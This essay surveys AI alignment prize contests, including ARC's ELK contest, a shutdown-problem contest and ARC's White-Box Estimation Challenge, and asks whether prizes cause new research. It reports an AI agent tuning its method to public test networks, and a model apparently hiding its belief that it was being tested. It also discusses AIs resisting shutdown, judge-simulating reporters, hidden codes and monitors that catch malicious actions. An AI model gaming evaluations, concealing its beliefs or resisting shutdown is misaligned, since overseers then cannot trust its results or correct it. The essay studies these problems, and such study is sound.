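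| Change the predictor's state to fit a different answer, then check that the results make sense | The reporter detects the change and acts out the results | Abram Demski |
| Train a series of reporters on gradually stronger predictors | A stronger predictor may start to think in an entirely new way | Derek Shiller; Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas; Oam Patel |

ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, which totaled $250,000 and averaged about $7,800. It also gave $24,000 for 24 honorable mentions. About one proposal in six won a prize. The combined $274,000 comes to roughly $1,390 per proposal, which would pay for 28 hours of work at $50 an hour.

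The $274,000 almost certainly includes the first round, because ARC presented its figures as totals and several first-round winners appear on the final list. It probably excludes the retroactive awards, because Kumar's $3,000 and Maxwell's $2,000 were too large for honorable mentions and too small for prizes. If it excludes all four retroactive awards, ARC spent $285,000 in total.

On that reading, the first round paid about $2,330 per proposal and the rest of the contest about $1,220. Later entrants may have sent in weaker work or repeated ideas that ARC had already answered. The judging may also have changed, since ARC admitted that its standards were slightly inconsistent between the two halves of the contest. It had made many "fuzzy judgment calls" and had no time to correct mistakes. For example, ARC was unsure whether one counterexample to the proposals about using fewer parts of the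 predictor counted as new, because it had the same structure as an older one but was not identical. Most of those proposals had other ingredients that took more work to break.

Nobody won the $50,000 prize. In January, 25 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had put the chance that it would be awarded at a combined 31% (*Will an Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize of $50,000 be awarded?*, 2022).

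ARC was pleased with the number and quality of the entries, and several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC. But most explored approaches ARC had already considered, and it had underestimated how many people would arrive at the same ideas. The contest therefore produced relatively few new solutions for the money ARC spent. Shortly afterwards, an ARC researcher put the chance of a full worst-case solution at perhaps one in three, and said that nine months of work had mostly ruled out an easy one.

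### Recruits and newcomers

ARC also wanted to teach people about its research and find some to hire. It had two researchers at the time, Christiano and Mark Xu. One of its board members told prospective entrants that the contest existed mostly to find potential recruits, and ARC said in the rules that a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. These aims explain why ARC was willing to pay for ideas it already had.

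Hilton later joined ARC. The job advert *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* lists him as one of the theory team's three permanent members, including Christiano. According to *Jacob Hilton*, a profile by MATS, which trains alignment researchers, he had previously worked at OpenAI on training models from human feedback, and he later became ARC's executive director. He already had experience in the field, so ARC might well have hired him without the contest.

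Marks is a better example of someone the contest may have drawn in. He was a graduate student in pure mathematics when he won, and his homepage, *Samuel Marks*, dates his Harvard doctorate to May 2023. In the summer of 2022, a few months after the contest, he took part in MATS. The MATS profile *Sam Marks* says he now leads the Cognitive Oversight team at Anthropic, an AI company. Another MATS profile, *Samuel Marks*, says his team works on how to detect that a language model is lying, among other problems. The timing suggests that winning $20,000 encouraged him, although he may already have been thinking of changing fields.

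The contest also reached people who did not win. One entrant later recalled that ELK was among the main topics of conversation in the Berkeley alignment community that winter, and that people held weekend retreats on it. The entrant guessed that at least 100 people, and perhaps more than 500, had engaged with the problem. The entrant also persuaded a friend to come to Berkeley to work on ELK, and the friend later became a research resident at Anthropic.

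The same entrant complained that ARC's report was long and dense, and that many readers couldn't tell how a solution to ELK would fit into a wider plan for alignment. The entrant also questioned the focus on the worst case, because it seemed odd to reject a method that would make an AI honest in most plausible worlds just because it fails in one strange world. ARC's reasons were partly practical. Nobody could yet test these ideas on the AI systems that ARC was worried about, and looking for any possible failure let researchers discard bad ideas in days. But it may also lead them to discard ideas that would have worked well enough.

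### ELK since the contest

ARC moved on to the more basic question of how to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains that in 2025 ARC settled on the more concrete goal of predicting a network's outputs better than one could by running the network on random inputs. *ARC's research agenda*, an outside critique, counts one concrete result so far, for a simple type of network with random weights.

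Mechanistic anomaly detection, one part of ARC's programme, is still close to ELK. It would flag cases where a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, as when footage looks good because of a screen in front of the camera. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher says this work is mostly set aside for now and that he can't explain how it would work. He also considers distinguishing an AI that makes the world good from one that makes the user think it is good a real technical problem, and says ARC has spent very little time on that problem recently.

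In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano announced that he was executive director again, with Hilton staying on as vice-president of research. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. That estimate covers a different and broader project than ELK, so it can't be compared directly with the one-in-three estimate from 2022.

Other researchers have since proved part of what ARC suspected during the contest. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define an honest answer as the one the AI considers most probable. If *Y* is the fact in question and *o* is everything the AI observes, the answer *y* is honest when

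Pr(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*) for every other answer *y*′,

using the AI's own probabilities. Suppose that the people giving feedback make no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that cannot tell apart AIs that perform equally well in training may then produce one that simulates the judges. If the judges make mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable AI will do so.

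The theorem doesn't rule out methods that examine the model's internals, which is where ARC had told entrants to look. It also assumes that people and the AI share basic concepts. ARC's counterexamples all depended on a mismatch between human and AI concepts, so the full problem is harder than the one in the proof, and Friedl and colleagues offer no solution.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes requiring the AI to state its beliefs about hidden facts in ordinary language, with mutually consistent probabilities. This remedy is partial because it covers only what the AI can put into words.

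Some recent methods resemble ideas from the contest. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model on judgments from weaker and stronger evaluators, labelled by strength, and then asks it to behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching. When several contest entrants suggested something similar, ARC objected that the model might learn only what each level of evaluator says, and then behave badly when asked about a level that never occurred in training. This objection again describes a worst case, and the method may still help in practice.

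The closest match to the most popular contest idea comes from Anthropic, and Marks is the last author. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal state in words, and another to reconstruct the state from the description. Both learn to minimise the average of

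‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

where *h* is the original state, a long list of numbers, and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. The reconstructions capture 60–80% of the variation in *h*. Anthropic used the method to check its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model apparently believed that it was being tested but didn't say so.

ARC's first counterexample seems to have appeared in some early experiments, where the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this by first training the models on readable summaries. They then tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the wording probably contains little secret information. The researchers still expect that codes would eventually appear under strong enough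 training pressure.

These tests would not catch ARC's harder counterexample, because a code carried by the choice of story would survive translation into French. The descriptions contain many false claims, such as naming a historical source that the text never mentions. Deleting false claims relevant to the text harms the reconstruction more than deleting irrelevant ones, although the pattern is noisy. The relevant ones may only convey the general topic, which would be harmless, but the second model still gets some of its information from false statements.

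## Whether prizes produce alignment research that would not otherwise exist

The AI Alignment Prize and ARC's 2022 contest both paid for good work, but it is harder to tell whether they caused any of it. LessWrong readers began arguing about this when the AI Alignment Prize announced its second-round winners, and later contests have added some evidence.

### Paying for work already under way

The main reply to the reader who objected to the second round's 67-page winner evidently came from Christiano, since its author wrote of the unspent prize money as his own. He wanted people who do good alignment work to have plenty of money. He argued that refusing to pay for work that would have happened anyway would "save" money only in the sense that he would have it instead of a researcher. He also thought that testing whether the prize had led to the research would backfire, because every winner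 would need a plausible story about how it had.

The objector agreed that such a test was hard to design, but thought this paper was a clear case. When an organiser asked how a rule could draw the line, the objector suggested leaving the rule unwritten, because entrants would game any explicit one.

Christiano's reply is a good reason to pay researchers well, but a weaker reason to do so through a contest, since a salary or grant provides a steadier income. Another reader's defence does depend on prizes. This reader agreed that early payments to established researchers use up money, but argued that they show everyone else that good work will be paid for. Promising people might then spend a year learning the subject. Expecting important new work within six months assumes that alignment is fairly easy and that many people can do it. The AI Alignment Prize lasted about fourteen months, so it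 barely tested this argument.

Two winners said the prize made a difference. Garrabrant wrote under the first-round results from Mowshowitz and colleagues that *Goodhart Taxonomy* had been in his drafts folder for months, about a fifth written, and would probably have stayed unfinished without the prize. He added that finishing it had got him writing in public. Kosoy said that without the prize she would probably have written her research agenda much later or not at all, because she is usually reluctant to publish anything without substantial theorems.

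An amateur said the prize had prompted real effort on alignment, mainly because it suggested that serious researchers wanted outside ideas and less because of the money. Another reader hurried to finish something for the second round and joked that the prize was working as intended, but then found the idea too slight for a post. Others reported no effect. One considered writing more to try to win the money but didn't. Another lost interest after the first round because the winners seemed to be people who would have done the work anyway, and forgot about the prize until it closed.

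These reports are better evidence that the prize led to publication than that it led to research. Garrabrant had already started his post, and Kosoy's reluctance was about publishing. Publishing such work is still valuable, since other researchers later built on both pieces. Together the pieces won $12,500, about a fifth of the prize money, but that share is a poor estimate of how much of the contest's output would not otherwise exist. Most winners never commented on the question, and the two who did may have overstated the prize's effect because it had just paid them. The comments also don't show what entrants would otherwise have done with their time. One participant suggested surveying the applicants, which would at least have reached people who don't post comments.

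### Who can afford to enter

One reader, who worked on LessWrong, looked through the winners and could not find anyone with a full-time project outside alignment. The winners all seemed either to work on alignment already or to have financial support that let them do so. The reader had not entered because they expected a winning entry to take about a month.

Turner replied that when he won in the third round, he was finishing his coursework and researching the computational design of molecules. He worked on whitelisting in his spare time. He had no research funding during the school year and worked part of the time as a teaching assistant. His case shows that someone without alignment funding could win, but it is weaker evidence that the prize caused the work, because he developed whitelisting for an application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI and extended it as the final project for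 a statistics course.

Another reader thought prizes might work if they were large and frequent enough for a productive researcher to live on. Judges would pay as soon as a piece of work met their standard, without waiting for a deadline, and would subtract any salary or grant the researcher had already received for it. This would direct money to people without other funding, but it would need a much larger budget. Kosoy won three times and earned $11,500 in about fourteen months. To make $100,000 a year (2,000 hours at $50), someone equally successful would have needed prizes about ten times as large.

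The reader who defended early payments also wanted funders to commit to a prize for a long period from the start. People will only spend six months developing an idea if they believe someone will still be paying at the end. Such a promise is expensive, and it means funders can't do what Mowshowitz and Slepnev did and stop when entries fall.

Another commenter concluded from Turner's account that a prize for the best work was the wrong approach, because beginners need small, gradual rewards. The commenter thought a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring might be more effective. Others suggested paying mentors a share of the prize when their students won. The objection was that experienced researchers are the field's scarcest resource, and most of those able to mentor already do. But in the same discussion Kosoy offered to mentor for about four hours a week and asked how to let people know,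 so there was at least a little unused mentoring capacity.

### A contest aimed at newcomers

AI Alignment Awards opened two contests in late 2022, aimed mainly at people who had never worked on alignment. One was on goal misgeneralization, in which an AI keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The other was on the shutdown problem of how to build a capable AI that doesn't resist being switched off. Entrants wrote 500 words and could attach longer material. The organisers advertised up to $100,000 for an exceptional entry but expected most prizes to be between $1,000 and $20,000. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, gave $75,000 towards the shutdown contest.

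AI Alignment Awards received 118 submissions. It gave seven prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, totaling $61,000, and five or six honorable mentions of $1,000 (the results give both numbers). That averages roughly $560 per submission, enough to pay for 11 hours of work at $50 an hour.

Elliott Thornley won the largest prize for theorems on why useful agents tend either to resist shutdown or to seek it, with a proposed way out. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for a short proof that two reasonable-looking rules conflict. The first rule covers two actions that leave the chance of shutdown the same, and tells the AI to prefer the one with the higher expected score. Under the second, if one action scores higher than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the AI should prefer that action. Four actions are enough to make the rules clash, as in this example:

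| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 11 | 1 |
| B | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| C | 90% | 1 | 11 |
| D | 10% | 0 | 10 |

The AI prefers A to B under the second rule, because A scores higher either way. It prefers B to C under the first rule, with an expected score of 9 against 2. It prefers C to D under the second rule, and D to A under the first, again by 9 to 2. These preferences are circular, so any solution to the shutdown problem must break one of the rules. Nate Soares, a judge, expected the result to be useful for checking other proposals.

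Judging by its list of winners, the contest did less well at finding newcomers. Thane Ruthenis, who won $11,000, had already won a prize from ARC. Another $6,000 went to a full research paper by Ethan Perez and three colleagues, who used language models to generate 154 sets of tests for language models. Perez advised the contest, so only the other three received money. The prize is unlikely to have caused that paper to be written. Snyder's proof and Thornley's theorems answer the contest's question much more directly, so they are more likely to be research that would not otherwise exist, though neither Snyder nor Thornley says in their entry what they would have done without the contest.

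### What the judging costs

When Mowshowitz and Slepnev closed the AI Alignment Prize, a reader asked whether some other use of the money would clearly do more good. The reply was that the prize was still a good way to spend money and that its main drawback was the time it took. Someone then asked whose time it took.

If each entry took two hours to read, discuss and answer, the AI Alignment Prize's roughly 99 entries would have taken about 200 hours. At $100 an hour for an expert, that is $20,000, a third of what the prize paid out. At the same rate, ARC's 197 proposals would have taken 394 hours, or about five working weeks for each of its two researchers. If each entrant to the AI Alignment Prize spent 20 hours, together they spent nearly 2,000 hours, ten times as much as the judges. The judges' time may still have been the greater loss to the field if they could have used it to do better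 research than the entrants.

On these assumptions, the last round, with ten entries, took 20 hours to judge. Judging was therefore taking less time when the organisers gave up, which fits Slepnev's complaint about the lack of growth. Organisers also spend time advertising a contest and answering questions, even when few people enter.

AI Alignment Awards planned to have students and other junior researchers screen the entries if there were many, and pass the best to senior judges. One researcher who had worked on corrigibility found this strange for a supposed research contest. Sam Bowman, who was helping with another AI safety prize, worried that large sums, subjective criteria and judges from a small circle would look "fishy" to established researchers. The organisers replied that they were not mainly trying to attract such researchers, and that the problems were still too vague for precise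 scoring.

### Very large prizes

The same vagueness is the main obstacle to a much bigger contest. In autumn 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, studied the idea of a contest worth tens of millions of dollars or more. The study took about 16 hours, so its numbers are guesses, but they give a sense of what the money would have to achieve.

The study estimated that people had spent 3.1 million hours on AI safety, and that the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems with a $1 million prize for each, had attracted 7 million hours of work in about 20 years. If an alignment contest attracted a fortieth as much work as those problems, it would add 175,000 hours. Each hour would cost about $570 with a $100 million prize and about $5,700 with a $1 billion prize. The study gave a 5% chance to an optimistic case in which the contest would attract ten times as many hours,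 reducing the cost per hour to a tenth.

Even $570 is far more than a researcher's wage. But the calculation assumes that somebody wins the whole prize, and a real solution might well be worth $100 million however many hours it took. The standard for winning is hard to write. The study asked for a question that nearly all alignment researchers accept, that outsiders can work on, and whose answer is easy to recognise. Mark Xu of ARC warned that outsiders would not put much effort into a contest they could win only by getting five alignment researchers to like their proposal.

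Rethink Priorities also doubted that a huge prize would attract the right people. Established computer scientists already earn good money and lose a lot by changing direction, so those who respond to the prize may not be the strongest. If most entrants already work on alignment, the contest only moves them from one problem to another. A prize might also buy just ten hours of somebody's attention, rather than the full-time work that high salaries would buy. Rethink Priorities was still "mildly excited" about the idea, but only if the organisers ran the contest especially well.

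Delaney thinks the prospects for specifying a solution had not improved much by July 2026, and is pessimistic about writing detailed technical criteria for a prize, even for a narrow part of alignment. A panel of varied experts could award billions of dollars once they agreed that alignment was solved, but Delaney expects progress to come in many small steps, which one big prize at the end would reward badly. Annual prizes for the best papers would fit better but would need more expert judging, some of which Delaney suggests advanced AI might later do.

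Delaney is more hopeful about contests on AI control, which means limiting the harm an AI can do even if it is misaligned. For example, an entrant could use a weak model to build a monitor that catches a stronger model's malicious actions, and judges can measure whether it reaches a set minimum accuracy within a limit on computing power.

Another answer to the specification problem is to award prizes in hindsight. One reader proposed a $1 billion fund to reward whoever had done the most to make things go well in each of ten years. Ten juries would judge each year, one per year over the following decade, and each jury would award $10 million. Nobody would need to define a solution in advance, but the reader admitted that everything would depend on choosing the juries.

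In replies to Delaney, Austin argued that supporters of prizes overrate money and underrate the work of finding entrants. Austin said organisers need to approach likely entrants directly, give fast feedback and make it easy to take part. Austin thought a blog's book-review contest had been very good at finding writers, while Open Philanthropy's highly paid essay prizes "weren't that good". For AI safety, Austin favoured something like a Nobel Prize, with a trusted panel and mostly prestige as the reward. Chris Leong replied that money can help create prestige. Slepnev had reached a similar view of money in 2019, and had no prestige to offer. A famous panel might provide it, but a prize for the year's best work would again go mostly to people who were already doing such work.

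### Contests with a measurable target

Several recent contests avoid the specification problem by setting a narrower task. Martian, an AI company, offered $1 million for interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and focused on models that write code because people can test code. The AIMO Interpretability Challenge (2026) asks for a method that predicts whether a model's response to a given problem is robust. Schmidt Sciences set up a competition in which one side creates deceptive models and the other must detect the deception without knowing what to look for.

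ARC also returned to contests in 2026, when it launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a company that runs such competitions. ARC described its earlier prizes as either more educational or less central to its research than this one. Entrants receive the randomly chosen weights of a neural network and must estimate its average output over random inputs. ARC hopes that methods for doing this will eventually reveal whether an AI would behave badly in situations too rare to find by testing.

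In simplified form, the score that AIcrowd uses is

error × max(*f*, *C*/*B*),

where *C* is the computation used, *B* is the budget and *f* is a minimum that stops very cheap guesses from winning. Lower is better. The obvious approach is to run the network on *n* random inputs and average the results. Its error is about *V*/*n*, where *V* measures how much the outputs vary, and its computation is *cn*, where *c* is the cost of one run. Above the minimum, its score is

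(*V*/*n*) × (*cn*/*B*) = *Vc*/*B*.

The *n* cancels out, so running the network more often does not help. An entrant has to find a better method.

The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is about as precise as a contest can be, but it still did not reward quite what ARC wanted. ARC expected the best methods to work from the network's weights without running it. But the best methods in the first phase were mostly clever forms of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The organisers made the networks wider and shallower for the second phase to help the other methods compete.

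Entrants also looked for weaknesses in the scoring. Binner (2026), in *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, pointed to an entry that seemed to treat the 50 public test networks differently from the 50 hidden ones. In *predicting a network without running*, a review of the first phase, the participant jamesrahenry describes two leading entries with scores about a thousand times better than any published method could explain. The organisers removed both. Another entrant found an error that roughly doubled the available computation, used it, then reported it and disowned the resulting score.

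jamesrahenry notes that the score prizes gave the first phase's 311 entrants a reason to keep their methods secret. ARC set aside $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second for the most useful algorithm accompanied by a written explanation. According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording*, winners must also release their code. Twenty participants published findings from the first phase. One team found that even a perfect version of the standard formula-based method would have placed only about fifth. Another participant proved that a popular way of choosing sample inputs was within 0.023% of the best possible in its class.

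Most of this research probably would not exist without the contest, because few people would have studied these particular networks unless ARC had asked. The same goes for any contest on a problem the funder made up. In such contests, the uncertainty is whether the answers are useful. ARC, for example, still has to show that methods for random networks carry over to trained ones.

According to nearly every late write-up that jamesrahenry reviewed, AI agents ran most of the experiments under human direction. One entrant produced an 82-page report without ever opening a code editor. ARC encourages this and wanted to see how far AI could get on a problem with a clear score. Entering takes less effort with AI, but a good result is then weaker evidence that the contest has found a talented researcher. One entrant noticed a sudden improvement and asked a second AI to check the first one's work.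 The first AI turned out to have tuned its method to the public test networks.

A score can catch some errors of this kind, but someone still has to check the explanations. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) ask entrants to disclose how they used AI and to label any explanation they have not verified. Judges may skip an entry if they find dubious claims stated with confidence. Software checks every submission for forbidden code, AI agents help investigate some of those it flags, and people review whatever remains unresolved. The second phase, with $100,000 in prizes, closed to submissions on 17 October 2026.
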